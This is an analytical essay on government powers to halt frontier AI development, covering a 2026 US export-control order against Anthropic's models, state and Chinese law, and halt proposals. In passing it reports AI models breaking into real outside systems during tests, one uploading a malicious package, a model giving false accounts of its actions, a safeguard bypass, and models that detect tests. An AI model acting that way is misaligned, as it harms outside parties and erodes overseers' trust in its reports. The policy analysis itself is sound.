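Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

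Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a supplier of its computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The White House heard about this. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a source close to Anthropic who said that officials first called and, without giving details, asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

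Anthropic received the formal letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order did not cover American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

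Negotiations followed, and on June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to a select group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions for lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models and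 their safeguards, provide staff to work alongside the testers, and set aside a share of its computing capacity for government research. The order had covered two existing models, but the resulting commitments also gave the government a say in future ones.

#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license to export something. The department had previously sent these letters to chip companies to block sales to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter to Anthropic the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the tool was familiar but that the order was unprecedented in covering every foreign national in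 the world.

The government can send the letter quickly. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not needed formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

Whether the order was lawful depends largely on whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it does. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology itself, and that potential access alone does not count. Fable's users receive answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. The department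 has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The Commerce Department could reply that distillation turns a model's answers into technology. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude finished programs. The letter was also weak because it applied to Canadians and Britons, while the rule it cited concerns military intelligence users in a listed group of countries, including Russia and China.

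Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is slightly more favorable to the government, calling its authority plausible on its face. He thinks export law applies most clearly to the model's weights, since they are the technology itself. It might also cover particular model answers if they contained information needed to build controlled items, such as cyberattack tools. A ban on all foreign use is harder to justify, and the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were unreliable. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

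Rozenshtein's point about the weights also affects how much export controls can restrict a company's internal work. The June order did not forbid Anthropic to train models, and the company's American staff could continue using Fable and Mythos. But a control on weights applies to foreign employees, and leading developers have many. The government could therefore slow a company's research considerably without ordering it to stop. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could also exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the fault.

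No court has decided any of this. Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency, so a company would have to argue that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers under the statute. Anthropic chose to negotiate. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, suggests that other companies may also get faster and better results by negotiating. A company that is losing customers every day may be better off settling quickly than pursuing a good legal argument, so the government can get its way even when its authority is doubtful.

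#### Who bore the disruption

Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of Fable, its best product, though many customers could still use its older models. Fable also returned with stricter filters. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes complaints that the model now blocked basic biology questions.

Besides losing access to the two models, customers faced extra work. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their internal tools, coding environments and automated systems for anything that might still send requests to the models, and to work out which of their staff were foreign nationals. Before switching to a substitute, a company might also have to check its contracts and industry rules.

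One customer, a small California legal software company called Legion LegalTech, sued. It had Canadian developers working from Canada and claimed a contractual right to use Fable. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the court to cancel the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

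The order also hurt safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was evaluating the two models when it lost access to them. An exemption for allied governments' testers would have avoided this at little risk.

Anthropic apologized to its customers, but neither it nor the government announced any compensation, so each party bore its own losses. Subscribers got at most a few extra days, until July 12, before Anthropic began charging separately for Fable.

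#### Safety measure or political pressure?

The administration says Anthropic brought the order on itself. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious flaw and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless. Kessler testified that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk.

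Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. Its tests showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including rivals' models and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. Chris Wysopal, who signed it, told Roytburg that disabling such models hurts defenders as well as attackers (*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, 2026).

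Critics suspected the government of acting on a grudge. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from defense work, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Two days after the export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon was right to expel the company. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Amazon's motives were also open to question, since it sells rival models.

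But the government then asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic once the company had strengthened its filters. Hostility toward Anthropic alone would not explain either decision. The bypass was also real, even if Anthropic is right that it revealed nothing new. On the public evidence, officials were probably sincerely concerned, and their distrust of Anthropic probably made them quicker to use a drastic remedy. Outsiders cannot establish more than that because the government never published its evaluation, and the law did not require it to.

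#### Licensing in practice

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Yet the June executive order had expressly declined to authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the president could not have created a licensing system through that order without a supporting statute.

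In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration has built such a system regardless. In his account, the order invites developers to submit models for review, and the treatment of Anthropic shows what can happen to a company that displeases the government. OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 on request until the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. Kessler nearly confirmed this reading in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

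The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. He also worries about favoritism, since no public rule would stop an administration from giving one political party early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other.

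People who disagree about regulation share much of this criticism. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to give the executive temporary power to restrict models, with court review. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes advance approval altogether. But he thinks the present arrangement may be worse than a formal regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, which at least has to follow set procedures and base its decisions on specific risks.

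The government could publish its criteria for reviewing a model and still keep its tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She points out that the government has long published the technical thresholds that bring a product under export controls, such as encryption strength, while keeping its assessment methods classified. If officials did the same for AI, developers would know in advance whether they faced a review.

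"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6, but two cases in one summer are weak evidence of a licensing system. Unlike most license applicants, the developers could not see the standard they had to meet, expect a decision by a deadline or appeal a refusal. The arrangement covers only release, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without asking for permission.

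Other federal powers are even narrower. The Pentagon's ban, which a federal appeals court upheld in September, affects defense work but does not restrict what Anthropic can develop. The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders depend on how a company obtained its data, not on how safe the model is. Emergency sanctions powers cover some cloud services but exempt "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

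### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report certain incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

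SB 53 does not allow the state to halt training or withdraw a model, but it does require a large developer to comply with its own published framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework contains a firm promise to stop, breaking that promise is therefore unlawful. This gives companies' voluntary promises some force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, and a $1 million penalty is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier model.

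Under SB 53, the state may not even learn of a serious incident. LawAI reads the law as requiring developers to report the theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or injury. A developer would often not have to report that its model had escaped its test environment and attacked another company. SB 53 also gives the state's emergency office no power to demand a follow-up report. Governor Newsom has since ordered officials to recommend amendments, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers those like the Hugging Face break-in.

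New York's RAISE Act changed more before it became law. The legislature's version of June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The final version requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but does not give that office the power to stop a model. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

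Either state's attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction under older laws, such as those on public nuisance. A judge would want convincing evidence of harm, which is hard to produce for an unreleased model. The state AI laws may not last. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) lists both laws among the possible targets of a Justice Department task force that the Trump administration set up to challenge state AI laws, though it had filed no lawsuits by then.

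### China

China has the most direct power over AI services. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can order a provider that breaks the rules to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. They can also have a foreign service blocked.

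The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank in Florida, describes this as a government veto over which AI products citizens may use and what those products may tell them. That description is accurate for products, but the measures exempt research and development that a company has not offered to the public. Much of their content concerns forbidden speech and personal data rather than risks such as a model resisting its developer's control. Several leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and a suspension cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

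Separate trial rules on research ethics, from 2023, apply earlier in development. They require institutions to have an ethics committee review certain sensitive research, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger people. The committee can suspend or end a project, but it usually belongs to the institution doing the research, so this is closer to supervised self-regulation than to a government order.

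China is also unusual in having a general compensation law that expressly mentions business suspensions. A company that proves its suspension was unlawful can recover its necessary running costs for the period, but not lost profits. Companies receive no compensation when regulators had good reason to suspend them.

### The powers compared

None of these laws clearly empowers a government to order a company to stop training because the model may be dangerous. The table lists what each law does allow.

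| Power | Trigger | Stage reached | Right of appeal | Provision on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | The Commission finds it "necessary and appropriate" | Release in the EU; reach over internal use and development is uncertain | EU courts | None |
| US: export control letter | Commerce Department's finding of a national security risk | Foreign access, including by the developer's foreign staff; in June 2026, all users in practice | Within the Commerce Department; very limited review in court | None |
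| US: voluntary review before release | The developer's consent, under threat of export controls | Release | None published | None published |
| California: SB 53 | Failure to publish, report or follow the developer's own framework | No power to stop; reporting covers release and some internal use | State courts | Fines up to $1 million per violation; nothing on the cost of a stop |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Failure to publish or report, or false statements | No power to stop | State courts | Fines up to $3 million; nothing on the cost of a stop |
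| China: suspension of a generative AI service | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | Services offered to the public | Administrative review, then the courts | Running costs, if the suspension was unlawful |

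## What should trigger a duty to stop, and who should decide?

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would let governments stop a company from training a dangerous model, a power they lack under existing law. Most reserve this power for possible catastrophes, but they differ on who must prove the danger and whether work can continue during a dispute.

### The main proposals

California came close to creating such a duty in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from releasing or using a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. Before training any very large model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down promptly, and would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models for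 their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Anthropic backed the milder SB 53 a year later, after considering the lessons of the failed bill, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

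The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from the model helping someone with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

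The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this means the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be some way off. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence". A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings. Courts could not review a provisional order on its own, except on constitutional grounds, so a company might be idle for six weeks before a judge considered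 whether the decision was reasonable. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could bring 10 years in prison.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would not cover a new model that the company trained from scratch by the same faulty method, unless the Secretary named that one too, so the bill is better suited to stopping individual models than to ending a line of development. It is unclear whether an order could stop a training run that has not begun, because the bill defines a frontier model by the computing power already used to train it.

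One clause would prevent a repeat of June 2026 by barring all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other agency could suspend one at all.

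The draft bill would make it hard for a judge to order a halt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who read the draft closely. Calvin found that the department must explain why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. He also found that the judge must consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, but is not told to consider the harm of letting development continue.

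#### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks later, Amodei called for considerably more than his company's bill would require. Under his principles, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check that safeguards worked as described.

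A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Finally, regulators could block any model that reached a set level of ability without matching safeguards. Amodei would let a qualified agency set those levels and proposes no figures himself, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

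#### A ban until rules exist

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September. The bill would pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set up its review process. Companies would then have to file plans with the agency before development and get its approval before release.

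The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently and have the agency supervise the destruction of any that existed. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill's definitions could cover systems that already exist. It counts as superintelligent any AI system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and some people would say that current frontier models already do. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban extends to "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave false accounts of its own actions, so on a broad reading the bill would require OpenAI to destroy it. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI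 systems, but the text leaves a great deal to the agency's judgment.

#### An international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the level at which the FRONTIER Act begins to apply. Members would track AI chips to catch cheating and also ban research that leads toward superintelligence. The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

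| Proposal | What triggers a stop | Who must prove what | Who decides | What stops | Appeal | Cost of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department must show "adequate evidence" | Secretary of Commerce | Training, release or internal use of a named model and its descendants | Hearing, then federal court | No compensation |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk from one of three causes | Commerce Department must persuade a judge that nothing else would work | A federal judge | Development, release or internal use of a model | Higher federal courts | The judge weighs harm to the developer |
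| Amodei's principles | Unacceptable risk, or high ability without matching safeguards; an automatic wait for much stronger models | Developers assess risk, and official or licensed testers check | A qualified agency | Training, release or internal use; during the wait, only work on successors | A "well-defined administrative process" | Developers stay liable for harm they cause |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced development until rules exist; superintelligence for good | Developers must win approval | Congress, then a new agency | All advanced development | Summary gives none | Summary is silent |
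| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, or research toward superintelligence | Nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous | Member governments | Large training runs and some research | Largely a matter for national law | Largely a matter for national law |

### Who should carry the burden of proof?

Anthropic's biology tests could not show whether the risk was low or high, and decision-makers would typically have evidence like this. When evidence is this weak, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose. A strict regulator could refuse almost every model if developers had to prove safety, while a government that had to prove danger could seldom act until people had been hurt.

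The argument for making developers prove their models are safe is that they know most about the models and chose to create the risk. US law already requires such proof from makers of new drugs and passenger aircraft, and Amodei cites those requirements as examples of the mandatory rules he wants. A drug company can give its product to several thousand patients and count the side effects, but nobody can run a comparable trial of whether a model would escape if it had the chance. A duty to prove safety might therefore amount to a ban, even if the legislature didn't intend one.

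Anthropic put the burden on the government, and Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, defended the choice after the leak. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, though "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Cimino compared the procedure to emergency orders for workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replies that ordinary hazards do ordinary amounts of damage, while a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. He adds that even under workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wants regulators to take a model down before they argue the case.

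The FRONTIER Act requires little proof for a stop of up to 45 days and more for a longer one. This makes sense because a short stop does less damage if it is a mistake, and investigators can use the time to look for better evidence.

Lawmakers can also avoid the problem by choosing a trigger that doesn't require proof of danger. Amodei's waiting period and MIRI's computing limit both do this. So does the simplest plan in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. They could not train new models, but they would still earn revenue from hardware that would otherwise stand idle. A milder version would reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, with the research results made public so that companies would gain little by disguising other work as safety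 research.

An auditor can check a number more easily than a judgment about danger. But a numerical rule stops safe work as well as dangerous work, and developers can sometimes get around it by finding methods that need less computing. The AI Futures Project says it would ideally regulate risk directly, and treats simpler rules as substitutes until reliable assessors exist.

### What would show that a line is unsafe?

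The incidents of summer 2026 are the best public evidence so far. OpenAI treated the cause of the July break-in at Hugging Face as repairable and resumed reinforcement learning after a two-week suspension.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had misbehaved by discounting evidence that their environment was real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal anything.

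The clearest fault was a configuration error in the test set-up. Anthropic had asked its models to attack targets that the company believed were imitations, and nobody outside would have been harmed without the error. If the set-up were the whole explanation, the right response would be to disconnect the test and carry on.

The evidence also counts against the models. A careful human tester who saw signs that a practice target was a real company would stop and ask, but these models did not. This is a reason to trust them less with real work, where instructions are often mistaken and no one has told them that the setting is simulated.

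It is harder to say whether the incidents justify abandoning a line of development. Two companies that build their models separately had similar failures within weeks of each other, and both partly blamed their practice tasks, which suggests a weakness in a widely used method. But both companies were also running risky tests without adequate barriers. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto considers the case for a slowdown to be the same whether the summer's hacks came from uncontrollable technology or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". The difference is decisive for a duty to abandon a line of development, because a company can correct negligence and keep the technology.

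A better test is whether the fault persists after a good-faith attempt to fix it. Anthropic is revising its practice tasks before it trains its next model. If that model no longer ignores signs that a target is real, the old tasks were probably at fault. If it still ignores them, and other developers who changed their tasks get the same result, there would be a serious case that the method itself produces reckless models. Regulators would also want to know whether outside safeguards could reliably contain the behavior. If the method's models keep failing and no available safeguard can contain the failures, that would be about as close as current science could get to proving a line of development unsafe.

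None of the disclosed incidents caused close to $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that the Hugging Face breach would therefore trigger nothing under Anthropic's draft. He is too pessimistic about reporting, since Cimino says the draft would require developers to report a model that breaks out and gains access to outside systems. But Mowshowitz is probably right that the breach would not trigger a halt. Because both bills concern the risk of a catastrophe, a small incident could count as evidence of a larger danger, but officials would have to show that the same model could foreseeably do vastly more harm than it had.

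Some members of Congress wanted a lower trigger after the breach. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a separate House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

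By October, eight states were suing OpenAI and had asked for a court order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards existed. They also wanted to bar the company from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it could ensure that those models would be aligned with human values. The second request targets a line of development, and a judge would have to rule on it without a statute defining what counts as proof.

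### When is a halt worth its cost?

A simple calculation shows how much evidence a decision-maker needs to justify a halt. Suppose that halting a line of AI development would cost $5 billion, and that continuing might cause $500 billion in harm. If the halt removes the risk completely, it is worth the cost whenever the probability of harm is above 5/500, or 1%.

Now suppose that rivals continue the same work, so that the halt removes only a fifth of the risk. Stopping then prevents an expected loss of only $100 billion times the probability, and the break-even point rises to 5%. In general, a halt pays when

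*p* > *C* / (*f* × *H*)

where *p* is the probability of harm if work continues, *C* is the cost of the halt, *H* is the size of the harm and *f* is the share of the risk that the halt removes.

Both answers are below one in ten, so the government would not need to show that disaster was likely. A legal test requiring near-certainty of disaster would allow many projects whose expected harms to society outweigh their expected benefits.

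The developer would bear the $5 billion cost of stopping, but it would not pay for $500 billion in harm, because it would go bankrupt first. If the most it could lose was $50 billion, stopping would make financial sense for it only if the probability of harm was above 10%, even if the halt removed all of the risk. At a probability of 5%, the company would be better off continuing, even though the public would be better off if it stopped. This conflict of interest is the main economic reason for a legal duty to stop.

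The formula treats all harm as something society can recover from, but extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI would allow no recovery. Giving *H* an enormous value to reflect this would make even a minute probability justify any halt, so the formula would no longer separate good reasons for stopping from bad ones. For harm of this kind, it is more sensible to decide directly how much risk is tolerable.

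The AI Futures Project suggested, as an example, a limit of about a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month for each leading company. If three companies operated at that limit for a year and a half, the combined risk would be about 42%. The project contrasts this with aviation, where regulators allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It chose such a high limit because it assumed that China would keep developing AI, and because it put the risk from an unrestrained race at 75%.

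The formula's second weakness is that those percentages are judgments, and other informed people would give very different ones. If credible estimates of *p* ran from 0.5% to 10%, they would fall on both sides of the 1% and 5% thresholds, and the calculation could not settle whether to halt. It would still clarify the disagreement, because anyone who opposed the halt would have to argue that *p* was below the threshold, not merely that disaster was unlikely.

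The cost figure is also too simple if it covers only the developer's losses. Delaying a model that would have sped up medical research by a year means that more people die, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, gives this as a reason not to stop altogether. But a halt can be shorter than a year. If a year cost $5 billion, 45 days would cost roughly $0.6 billion, and the break-even probability would fall to about 0.12%, or 0.6% if rivals continued. This applies only if 45 days is enough time to find and repair the fault, since otherwise the halt just postpones the danger.

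### The problem of false alarms

Dangerous lines of AI development may be rare, in which case most alarms will be false even if the tests are fairly good. If 10 of 1,000 lines are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones would flag 9 dangerous lines and 99 safe ones, so 11 of every 12 halts would be mistakes.

On the earlier figures, stopping all 108 lines would still be worthwhile. It would cost $540 billion and prevent $4.5 trillion of harm if each halt removed the whole risk, or $900 billion if each removed a fifth of it. But a regulator that was wrong eleven times out of twelve would soon lose public support, and each company it stopped by mistake would have a legitimate grievance.

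A second test during a brief halt would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and was independent of it, nearly half of the lines that failed both would be dangerous. Independence is hard to achieve with AI, because a model that can detect one test and behave well during it may also detect the next.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest choosing measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared danger never appears. This is a good reason to build testing capacity now, since better tests reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. It is less useful for deciding whether to impose a halt that can only work if it is expensive.

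### Why a developer might not look

A law that stops dangerous models gives companies a reason not to learn that their models are dangerous. The developer that tests most thoroughly will find the most faults, and may be the first the government stops. A legal penalty worsens this problem, which Williams and Freund also raised about companies' voluntary promises.

The usual reply is to require testing by outsiders. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organization. If that organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Developers would still choose and pay the organization that examines them. To discourage leniency, the bill would revoke an organization's license if models it approved proved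 inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice.

Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour rule but would register evaluators rather than license them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

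Compulsory reports can also become a formality. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that any law could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy. A fixed waiting period is harder to game because it applies regardless of safety test results. But Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities, which gives companies a reason to describe each new model as a modest improvement.

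### Who might misuse the power

A company that helps write the threshold for its own shutdown has an interest in setting it high, and regulated companies often gain influence over their regulators, a problem economists call regulatory capture. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The magazine also objects that Anthropic's draft bill concentrates power in one federal department and could prevent states from passing stronger laws.

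The high threshold is weak evidence of capture, though, because the FRONTIER Act has the same figures and Cimino says Anthropic took them from California law. The procedure is more suspicious because Anthropic's draft is clearly weaker there than the bill already before Congress.

The weaker procedure also has an innocent explanation. After the export order of June 2026, Anthropic had reason to fear how an administration might use such a power. Bullock accepts that someone who cared about safety might still limit the emergency power if they did not trust the president to use it fairly. The FRONTIER Act would give the final decision to a single political appointee, the Secretary, who would have to consult the department's AI security chief but could ignore the advice. The Secretary would, however, have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish the final orders.

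Measures against one kind of abuse can make the other worse. A demanding court test makes it harder for a president to punish a company, but it also makes it easier for a company with good lawyers to keep a dangerous model running. Rules that apply equally to everyone avoid some of this conflict. The AI Futures Project observes that a government can't use a uniform limit on computing to punish one company, but that both governments and companies could put pressure on the people who assess each company's risk.

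Another protection is to let more than one authority act. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they followed every rule. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports but leave general laws in place, so a state could still bring a suit like the one against OpenAI. Calvin read Anthropic's draft as preventing states from suspending a dangerous model. After the criticism, Cimino promised to make clear that states could regulate a company's ability to shut a model down.

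### Rivals abroad

President Trump has the simplest objection to any halt. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and added that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. Amodei, who worries about authoritarian states, makes a more careful version of the same argument.

This argument is about *f*, the formula's term for the share of the risk that a halt removes. If China builds the same thing a few months later, *f* may be small. If China takes the lead and is less careful, *f* could be negative, and then no probability of harm would justify a unilateral halt.

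But a halt in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. So *f* is probably larger than the simple version of the argument implies. Washington can also restrict China's access to advanced chips during a halt. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Amodei agrees with him on this point. Even a 90-day wait would use only part of that lead.

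The argument is much stronger against a long halt. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, and concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause first, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as competition allowed. Sanders and Casar would also halt development in the United States while the government sought a worldwide ban. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

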